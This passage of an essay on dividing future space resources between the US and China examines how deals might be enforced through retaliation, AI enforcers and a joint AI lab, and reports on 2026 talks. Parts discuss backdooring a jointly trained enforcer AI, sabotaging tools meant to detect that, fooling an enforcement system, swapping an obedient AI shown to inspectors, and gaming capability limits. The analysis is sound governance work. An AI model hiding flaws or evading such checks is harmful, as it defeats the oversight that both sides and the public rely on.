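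Waiting without such a pause would also settle the future, perhaps in favour of whichever government happened to win. Forethought argues that a future divided between two powers would allow more comparison of different ways of life and more trade between people with different values. The parties could also agree only on who owns the resources, so that under an even split each side would remain free to change its mind about how to use its half.

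A deal between two countries to divide the solar system would constrain everyone else. Forethought argues that early deals benefit all the parties and hurt nobody else, but this is doubtful when the Outer Space Treaty forbids any nation to appropriate what the two countries are dividing. The countries that govern Antarctica faced a similar complaint in 1982, when Malaysia's prime minister argued that the continent's uninhabited lands did not belong to the colonial powers claiming them. A deal between two powers would be easier to defend if it reserved shares for the rest of the world, although those shares would reduce what the two powers expected to gain.

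### Caps and ways out

Limiting how much the parties can commit would reduce the damage from a mistake. For private deals, Forethought suggests a cap of perhaps 10% of each party's eventual claim. If the two powers followed the same rule, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would have about 1,000. The gamble would then be worth about 3,000 units to each side instead of 100. That is 87% of the utility gain from an even split, although the winner gives away only a tenth of its resources.

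This is because, with logarithmic utility, the first small share makes most of the difference to the loser. *Carving up the future*, a forum post, suggests that people who are unsure which future they want may still agree on some to rule out. A cap of this kind fits that approach, because the two sides would rule out a future in which one of them has almost nothing and leave most of the resources for later decisions. For a side with linear utility, however, a small deal has no more insurance value than a large one.

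The parties could also agree on grounds for voiding the deal. Courts already cancel contracts that people signed under duress or by mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. Forethought proposes that the parties go further and let a future AI model cancel the agreement if it concluded that one party had seriously misjudged the terms, given what that party could have known at the time.

The model would have to distinguish such a misjudgement from ordinary regret. A winner that has to share will wish it had not signed, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down turns out not to have needed insurance. Under an even split, the winner could gain 5,000 units by persuading the model that its regret was evidence of a misjudgement. The parties would therefore need to agree on a narrow definition of misjudgement before either knew which of them would win.

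### The price of a review date

Governments that are wary of a permanent deal could sign a temporary one. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit both sides to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. By then, both sides should know more about what the resources are worth and what they want to do with them.

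They would also know more about who was winning. Suppose almost all the resources are still undivided at the review, and one side then has a 95% chance of dominating if the talks fail. If the two divide the surplus equally, the leader gets 8,154 units and its rival gets 1,846. Before either side knows whether it will lead, this prospect is worth about 3,900 units to each, compared with 5,000 under a permanent even split. If the leader bargains hard enough to leave its rival only the minimum, the prospect is worth about 126 units to each, hardly more than having no deal.

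The review would also give each side a reason to race. If they would divide the surplus equally, being the leader on that date would be worth about 6,300 units more than being the follower. Under a permanent split that both sides kept, the leader would get no larger share. Forethought warns that a race for bargaining position could make the original agreement break down before the review began. The side losing the race would be a declining power in Fearon's model, and it would know the date by which it had to act.

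Forethought's example of a review clause comes from *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Seven of the twelve countries that signed it claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty froze those claims without settling them. It runs indefinitely, but from June 1991, thirty years after it came into force, any country with a vote could call a conference to review it. A majority there could propose an amendment, which would take effect only if every voting country ratified it. If they had not all done so within two years, any party could give two years' notice and leave. A dissatisfied country could therefore have left in about 1995.

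According to Forethought, the signatories included the clause partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and the clause arguably made the treaty possible. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a 1989 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, argued that people had exaggerated the importance of the 1991 date, because the parties already met regularly and amending the treaty would be as difficult at a review conference as at any other time. However, the right to leave after a failed amendment did give an unhappy country a new threat it could make.

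The approaching date affected the talks about mining, which the original treaty did not mention. The voting countries decided in 1981 to negotiate rules for it, partly because they thought agreement would be much easier before anyone made a major discovery. Forethought's early deal follows the same logic. The countries wanted the rules in place before 1991 to show that they could handle new problems, and they adopted a convention in 1988. But Australia and France then decided not to bring it into force, as the Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts, and pushed for the protocol that now bans mining. Antarctica thus supports negotiating early, but it also shows how soon governments can change their minds about what they want from an agreement.

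The Lowy Institute notes that no country called a review conference of the Antarctic Treaty in 1991, although the option remains open. This is only mildly reassuring about space, because nobody had found Antarctic minerals that were clearly worth extracting, and no country was quickly gaining the power to take the whole continent. Also, under the treaty, nothing a country does while it is in force can strengthen a territorial claim, so building more stations before 1991 would not have gained any country more land.

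Research in Antarctica could earn a country a vote, and nine more countries gained one between 1981 and 1988, just before or during the mining talks. Some may have wanted a say in the new rules, although the existing members also encouraged others to join. A similar clause for space could discourage rivals from rushing to establish legal claims before a review, but it could not remove the bargaining power that a rival would gain from faster economic growth.

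The mining ban has a stricter review clause. Until 2048, only unanimous agreement among the voting countries can change it. After that, any of them can call a conference, but an amendment needs a three-quarters majority and the consent of all 26 countries that had a vote when they signed the protocol, according to *The Antarctic Treaty* by ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups. The ban does not expire in 2048, contrary to a common belief.

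An agreement on space could similarly keep the original shares in force unless both sides agreed to change them. A leader could then ask for better terms at a review, but it would still be bound by the old ones if the talks failed, so the insurance would keep most of its value. The same rule would make mistakes hard to correct, because whichever side benefited from a mistake could refuse to change it.

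## How an agreement between rivals could be enforced

The mining ban in Antarctica has held even though nobody could force a great power to obey it. No country could take the whole continent by breaking the ban, and a country that broke it would still have to deal with the others afterwards. A deal to divide space resources would be harder to uphold. Once one side thought it could take nearly everything by breaking the deal, it would have little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought considers several stronger ways to enforce such a deal, most of which depend on AI that does not exist yet.

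### Balanced growth and retaliation

Two rivals could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither gets far enough ahead to dominate the other. If one grew faster than agreed, or took more than its share, the other would retaliate. While the balance lasted, neither would have a reason for preventive war, because Powell's condition for war requires relative power to shift.

To keep the balance between them, the leader would have to slow its own growth or help its rival grow faster. In the growth example with outputs of 60 and 40, the leader grows by 6% in the first year and its rival by 4%. If the leader handed over 0.48 units of its new output, both would grow by 5.2%. That is less than 1% of the leader's output, but this share rises as the economies grow. Once both were ten times as large, the leader would have to hand over 8% of its output every year.

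Whether the two sides would keep such a deal depends on what a cheater gains before the other responds. Game theorists call a situation that the same players face again and again a repeated game. Let *g* be the one-time gain from cheating and *l* the amount that the cheater loses in every later period because cooperation has ended. Cheating does not pay if

*g* ≤ δ*l*/(1 − δ).

Each side keeps the deal if the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the discounted value of the cooperation it would lose. Suppose the disputed resources yield 10 units a year and each side gets 5 under the deal. A cheater gets 8 for one year, after which the deal collapses and the two sides together waste 4 units a year on arming, leaving each with 3. Compared with keeping the deal, the cheater gains 3 once and then loses 2 every year. If δ, the value today of one unit received next year, is 0.9, those losses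 are worth 0.9 × 2/0.1 = 18 today, six times the gain, so both sides keep the deal. They would cheat only if δ were below 0.6.

This calculation assumes that the victim notices within a year. If a cheater could collect its extra 3 units each year for five years before the other side responded, cheating would benefit it more than complying, even with δ at 0.9. Forethought therefore lists three requirements: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single breach can be decisive, and both sides are patient.

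A deal is harder to enforce when a breach might be decisive. Suppose that cheating also has a chance *q* of giving the cheater all 10 units in every later year. With δ at 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 50 and cheating is worth 35 + 63*q*, so cheating is the better choice once *q* is above 24%. Patience protects the deal against small breaches, but it helps little here because a patient cheater also puts a high value on owning everything. However patient the two sides are, cheating is better once *q* is above 29%.

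The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the chance of a decisive breach low by restricting defences. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to build no more than two missile defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each, so neither could hope to strike first and then shoot down the missiles the other had left to retaliate with. Forethought suggests that rivals dividing future resources might similarly each leave the other a way to disable its most important capabilities. A side would then need a much larger lead before it could gain by breaking the deal.

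The treaty's history also shows how slowly states respond to a breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States could safely argue about it for six years because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from an American attack. In 2002 the United States left the treaty after giving the required six months' notice.

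Delays of that length would be dangerous if economies doubled every few months. A cheater that secretly doubled its industry twice as fast as the deal allowed would be four times as large as its rival after two of the agreed doubling times. The rival would have two years to notice and respond before the gap became that wide if the deal allowed one doubling a year, but only four months if it allowed one every two months. The two sides may therefore have to limit how fast both grow as well as what share each gets. Forethought doubts that even this would be enough, since one side might build up the decisive technology in secret.

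Another weakness of retaliation is that it also hurts the victim. In the example, the victim loses 2 units a year if it ends the deal, so after a breach it would rather forgive the cheater and continue, and a rival that expects to be forgiven has nothing to lose by cheating.

### AI systems that bind their owners

A government could commit itself to punishing breaches by handing the decision to an AI system that will retaliate even when retaliation no longer serves any purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, but expects it to be far less crude, because an AI system could answer a small breach with a small penalty. The rival would then know that it could not gain by cheating a little at a time.

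An automatic system can also retaliate by mistake. In their essay on nuclear deterrence, Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that launches missiles unless its owners send a coded cancellation at regular intervals. A failed communications link could start a nuclear war. If a system had a 1% chance each year of retaliating without cause, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. If two rivals each built one, each would face the risk of a mistake by either system. Mistakes would matter much less if the penalty were small and the owner could repair the damage.

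A side could also install a system that automatically penalizes it for breaking the agreement. Patell and Guest propose such penalties for an American promise of restraint. In a two-sided deal, each party could accept them if the other did too. Because a fixed fine would become trivial as the economy grew, the system could instead destroy a fixed share of its owner's industry.

The share of a cheater's resources that the enforcement system must be able to destroy depends on what the cheater could gain. If breaking an even split would double a side's resources, the system would have to be able to destroy half of everything the cheater then owned. If the cheater had a 30% chance of disabling the system first, the share would rise to 71%. Above a 50% chance, no penalty would be large enough. A government would be reluctant to give an AI system the power to destroy most of its economy, especially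 if a rival might fool the system into doing so.

Each side would also need to know what the other's AI system would actually do. Forethought notes that this is the original problem of observation again, now applied to the AI systems. A country could show inspectors an obedient system and connect a different one to the weapons. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that an AGI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart understood which commitments the AGI had made. Sceptics ask how the inspector would know that the copy was true. Even a true copy might not be enough, because nobody can yet reliably predict from a model's weights how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

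### Commitments that collide

If these problems were solved, each side could use the same technology to make threats. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or die. But if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, argues that AGIs could be drawn into a contest of this kind, because whoever commits first can shape the behaviour of everyone who learns of the commitment before making their own. All of them would do better to learn about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by going first, so they may make permanent commitments before thinking them through. Human threats are usually less rigid because people find it hard to bind their later selves,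 whereas an AGI might be able to bind itself just by changing its code.

The ability to commit can leave both sides worse off. Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide and would settle on 50 each if neither could commit. Now suppose each can install a system that will fight unless its side gets 70. If only one side installs it, the other gives in and takes 30. If both install it, each without knowing that the other has, they fight and end up with 20 each. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each installs the system with probability 2/3. They fight 44% of the time and expect about 37 units each, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

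Commitments can collide even when neither side is greedy. In the post's example, two AGIs both resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, they go to war over the difference.

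The two rules can give similar shares, but even a small difference can prevent a deal between two systems built never to yield. Suppose one side values every unit equally, while the other needs four times as many units to be twice as well off, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule gives the first side 67% of the total, and the other rule gives it 62%. If the first side insists on its 67% and the second insists on the 38% it would get under the other rule, their demands add up to 105%. Two human negotiators would probably split the difference.

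The post presents these claims as weakly held and leaves open whether the problem is large. Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible could do harm, because a side whose threats are easier to believe may make more of them. He also describes a partial remedy in which each side commits to its demands on the condition that, if the demands clash, both will try another way of settling before they fight.

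In the example with 100 units, the safeguard could be a lottery in which the winner takes 70 and the loser 30. Both sides would then rely on the lottery and always install their systems, and each would expect 50. The lottery would have to work, because if it failed and the systems fought anyway, each side would get 20, less than the 37 it could expect if there had never been a lottery.

Governments that wanted to avoid a conflict could agree on terms first and then install their systems together. This is easier while neither side knows who will lead, because both gain from an early deal. It is harder if each government fears that the other is already building its own system.

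### An enforcer that both sides build

The two sides could also create a third party strong enough to hold both to the deal. Forethought imagines an impartial military, built by the United States and China and run by AI systems bound to enforce the terms. It would have the same role as the sheriff in Fearon's gunslinger story.

States have sometimes created a common authority to enforce rules among them. The American states gave a new federal government control over armies and war, and the members of the European Union gave up some of their sovereignty in return for common rules. Rival great powers have never done this for the whole world, because if an institution were strong enough to restrain them, rivals would want to capture it. Its human officials could take bribes, obey their home governments or change sides. Supporters of an AI enforcer argue that AI systems could follow a fixed set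 of rules indefinitely and let both sides check that they did. If so, AI could end the commitment problem that makes rising and declining powers fight.

The American example offers limited reassurance, because states that had created a common authority could still fear losing control of it. In 1860 and 1861, southern states that feared for the future of slavery under a government they no longer controlled left the union, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people.

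An enforcer would not have to be stronger than everyone else. Suppose the leader has 9 units of military force and its rival has 1, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force in the fight. The prize is worth 10 and war costs the leader 2. Against the rival alone, the leader would expect 9 − 2 = 7 from war, which is more than the 5 it would get from an even split. If an enforcer with 2.9 units, about a third of the leader's force, joined the weaker side, the leader would expect just under 5 from war and would no longer do better by fighting than by splitting the prize.

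The enforcer would have to keep growing, though. If the leader's forces doubled and its rival's did not, the enforcer would need 6.7 units. A leader that paid for the enforcer could weaken it by cutting its budget, so the enforcer would probably need its own industry, perhaps with its own share of space resources. The rivals would also have a reason to try to capture it. If the leader gained control of a 2.9-unit enforcer, the leader's chance of winning would be 92%, higher than if the enforcer had never existed.

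Forethought thinks capture would be a smaller danger if both sides designed the controlling AI systems together and made them hard to tamper with. But either side might hide a flaw in a system it helped to train, and might also sabotage any tool the other side would use to find it. Those tools would therefore need to be checked too, as would whatever was used to check them, with no obvious place to stop.

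Supporters reply that an agreement needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative. Fearon's model can be used to estimate roughly how much that is. In the original example, the declining side could get 4 by fighting now, and an enforceable contract would give it 4.5. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, it should accept the contract only if it is at least 89% sure that the enforcer is sound. The rising side expects 2 from a war now, so it could offer 6 of the 10 units and still do better than by fighting. The declining side would then need to be only 67% sure.

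A generous deal can therefore make up for imperfect checks. If the enforcer is safe only when three independent safeguards all work, and each is 95% reliable, the chance that it is safe is about 86%. That is too low to justify the contract worth 4.5 but high enough to justify the one worth 6. The two sides would have to estimate these chances with no record of how such an enforcer behaves, and their estimates could differ widely.

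Rivals might find it easier to trust an enforcer than it seems today. By the time one is possible, AI systems may already run much of each country's economy and armed forces, and leaders who rely on them might accept their advice that a deal is safe. The AI systems could jointly train a successor, or hold its weights in joint custody so that neither side could change them alone. But leaders who accept this advice also depend on the AI systems having no interest of their own in the result.

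The enforcer also has to exist before one side wins. The leader could prolong talks about creating it until the rival could no longer gain from war, so the rival would have reason to attack during the talks unless early steps, such as a small joint force that already controlled some weapons, convinced it that the leader meant to create the enforcer.

Faster AI progress makes promises about the future harder to believe, but it also gives both sides more reason to negotiate while they still can. One critic of the hope that this will lead to agreement replied that the prospect of losing everything might lead to war first. Much depends on whether AI becomes good at enforcing deals before it becomes good at winning wars, and nobody has shown which will come first.

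A successful enforcer might keep its rules for as long as it lasted, and those rules would reflect the interests of whoever held power when it was built. If the AI systems were loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could use the agreement to divide the world's resources among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing. Making the enforcer impossible to tamper with would protect it from capture but would also make its mistakes impossible to correct.

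### Merging what the two sides depend on

Rivals could instead combine important functions, so that each would suffer if the partnership ended. The early members of what became the European Union did this with trade policy and competition rules, partly to make another war between them less likely. Forethought suggests that great powers could centralise functions that each now performs separately.

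The most developed proposal concerns AI itself. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. They argue that simpler agreements would fail. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means losing the medicines and wealth it could bring. Each side could instead promise to share its best model, which would cost almost nothing to copy, but either could secretly keep a better one.

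The joint laboratory is meant to solve this by building the best model. It would merge leading American and Chinese companies, recruit the best researchers from both countries, and receive both governments' investment in AI. It would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. Researchers would take ideas home. A company would normally try to prevent this, but it would help here because the purpose is to keep the two countries level.

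Goldstein and Salib recognise that equal models are not enough, because a country with 10,000 times more computing power could run 10,000 times as many copies. They therefore propose that the two countries also agree to a roughly equal split of the computing power for running models. This part of the plan looks much harder to carry out than the shared research. The United States has spent years limiting China's access to advanced chips, and it would have to help China match its computing power instead. Both countries would also have to check for hidden data centres.

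The shared laboratory also has to stay ahead of everyone. If either government thought a secret project could overtake it, that government would have the same reason to cheat as before, and it could give the project everything its researchers had learned at the laboratory. Putting most of the world's best researchers and chips in one place would make a secret rival harder to build. But it would also give a government that seized the site a very large advantage, unless the weights and chips were divided between the two countries from the start.

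Even equal access to AI might not keep the two economies level. In Davidson's growth equation, the larger economy would still pull away. In Sytsma's model, if the technology gap stays at zero and hardware is plentiful, the gap in how widely the two economies use AI fades, and the other gaps fade after it. A joint laboratory would therefore be enough to prevent a permanent lead if Sytsma is right about how economies grow. Under Davidson's equation, the two countries would also have to trade freely or share output.

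Mutual dependence can also weaken over time. As the growth example showed, ending trade sets a leader back by much less time once its economy is growing very fast. A merger would keep a fast-growing leader from leaving only if separating would harm it more as it grew. Sharing a function that the leader could not quickly rebuild, such as the production of its most advanced chips, would do this better than sharing a market.

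The two countries could use several of these mechanisms at once. A joint laboratory would keep their AI similar, which would make balanced growth easier, and an enforcer could handle breaches too large for retaliation to deter. Forethought is unsure whether an agreement with such high stakes could be enforced but is more hopeful than not. It also notes that leaders may reject the best methods simply because they are strange and untried.

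### What reliable promises would leave unsolved

If AI did make promises between states fully reliable, it would remove the commitment problem in its basic form. A rising country could commit not to become much stronger, or to compensate its rival for the shift in power, and the declining country would have no reason to attack. Rivals could also draw lots for something they could not divide, because the loser could no longer go back on the result.

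Reliable promises would also help rivals deal with the problem of private information. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not reveal its strength without spoiling its plan of attack. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other in private, and have them report back only what was needed to reach a bargain. A state could then show that it was strong without revealing why. In some cases this might be impossible even for very capable systems, because a vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

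Conflicts would remain where commitments collide or where the parties do not mind fighting. In the opening example, A and B divide a prize of 100, and the bargaining range is 20 units wide. If each side valued a one-unit loss to its enemy half as much as a one-unit gain for itself, the range would shrink to about 7. If they valued the two equally, the range would disappear, and even a completely reliable promise could not produce a deal that both preferred to war.

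Pure spite of this kind is probably rare, but governments often care about their position relative to a rival as well as their own prosperity, and this concern has a similar effect. Clifton adds that AI systems could acquire such preferences by accident. Training that rewards a system for doing better than its opponents also rewards it for harming them.

The greatest obstacle may be that early AGIs could be able to start a destructive war before they can read each other's inner workings or design successors that others could trust. Designing such a successor also takes time, and a side that spent a year on it might fall behind a side that did not. Promises could therefore be hardly more reliable than they are now during the period when power shifts fastest.

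### Talks and proposals in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much more modest measures. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

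*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. Both describe exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions limits, inspections or penalties. The governments do not even use the same name for the subject, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and the Chinese government still calls AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

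The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a human who approves whatever an AI system recommends looks much the same from outside as one who makes the decision.

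If both countries kept this promise, it would also rule out some of the mechanisms described above. An AI system that retaliates without human approval is useful because no human can stop it. Requiring approval lowers the risk of an accidental war, but it also makes it possible again for leaders to forgive a breach.

Neither government has shown interest in balanced growth. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

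A communication channel for incidents could still prevent a war that began with a misunderstanding, and it could be a first step towards a stronger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty nine years later. If METR is right about how fast AI is improving, the United States and China may have less time than that to get from a hotline to a treaty.

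AI companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratories would agree on these limits and would need safeguards before each increase in capability.

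Rivals that agree to limit their AI models also need to agree on how to measure them. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so better models have lower scores.

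Laboratories might get around a limit on perplexity through more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. This can make a model far more useful without making it much better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A laboratory could therefore stay within the limit and keep pulling ahead. This problem of observation arises even between companies in one country, and it would be worse between rival states, which have more to hide and more to gain from hiding it.

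An effective limit on AI capability that applied equally to everyone would help a declining side, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. But the leader would have a strong reason to ask for a higher limit shortly before the others reached it, so the agreement would need a rule, outside the leader's control, for when to raise it. The limit would also apply only to AI models, so a country could comply fully and still use its larger industry to take most of the solar system.
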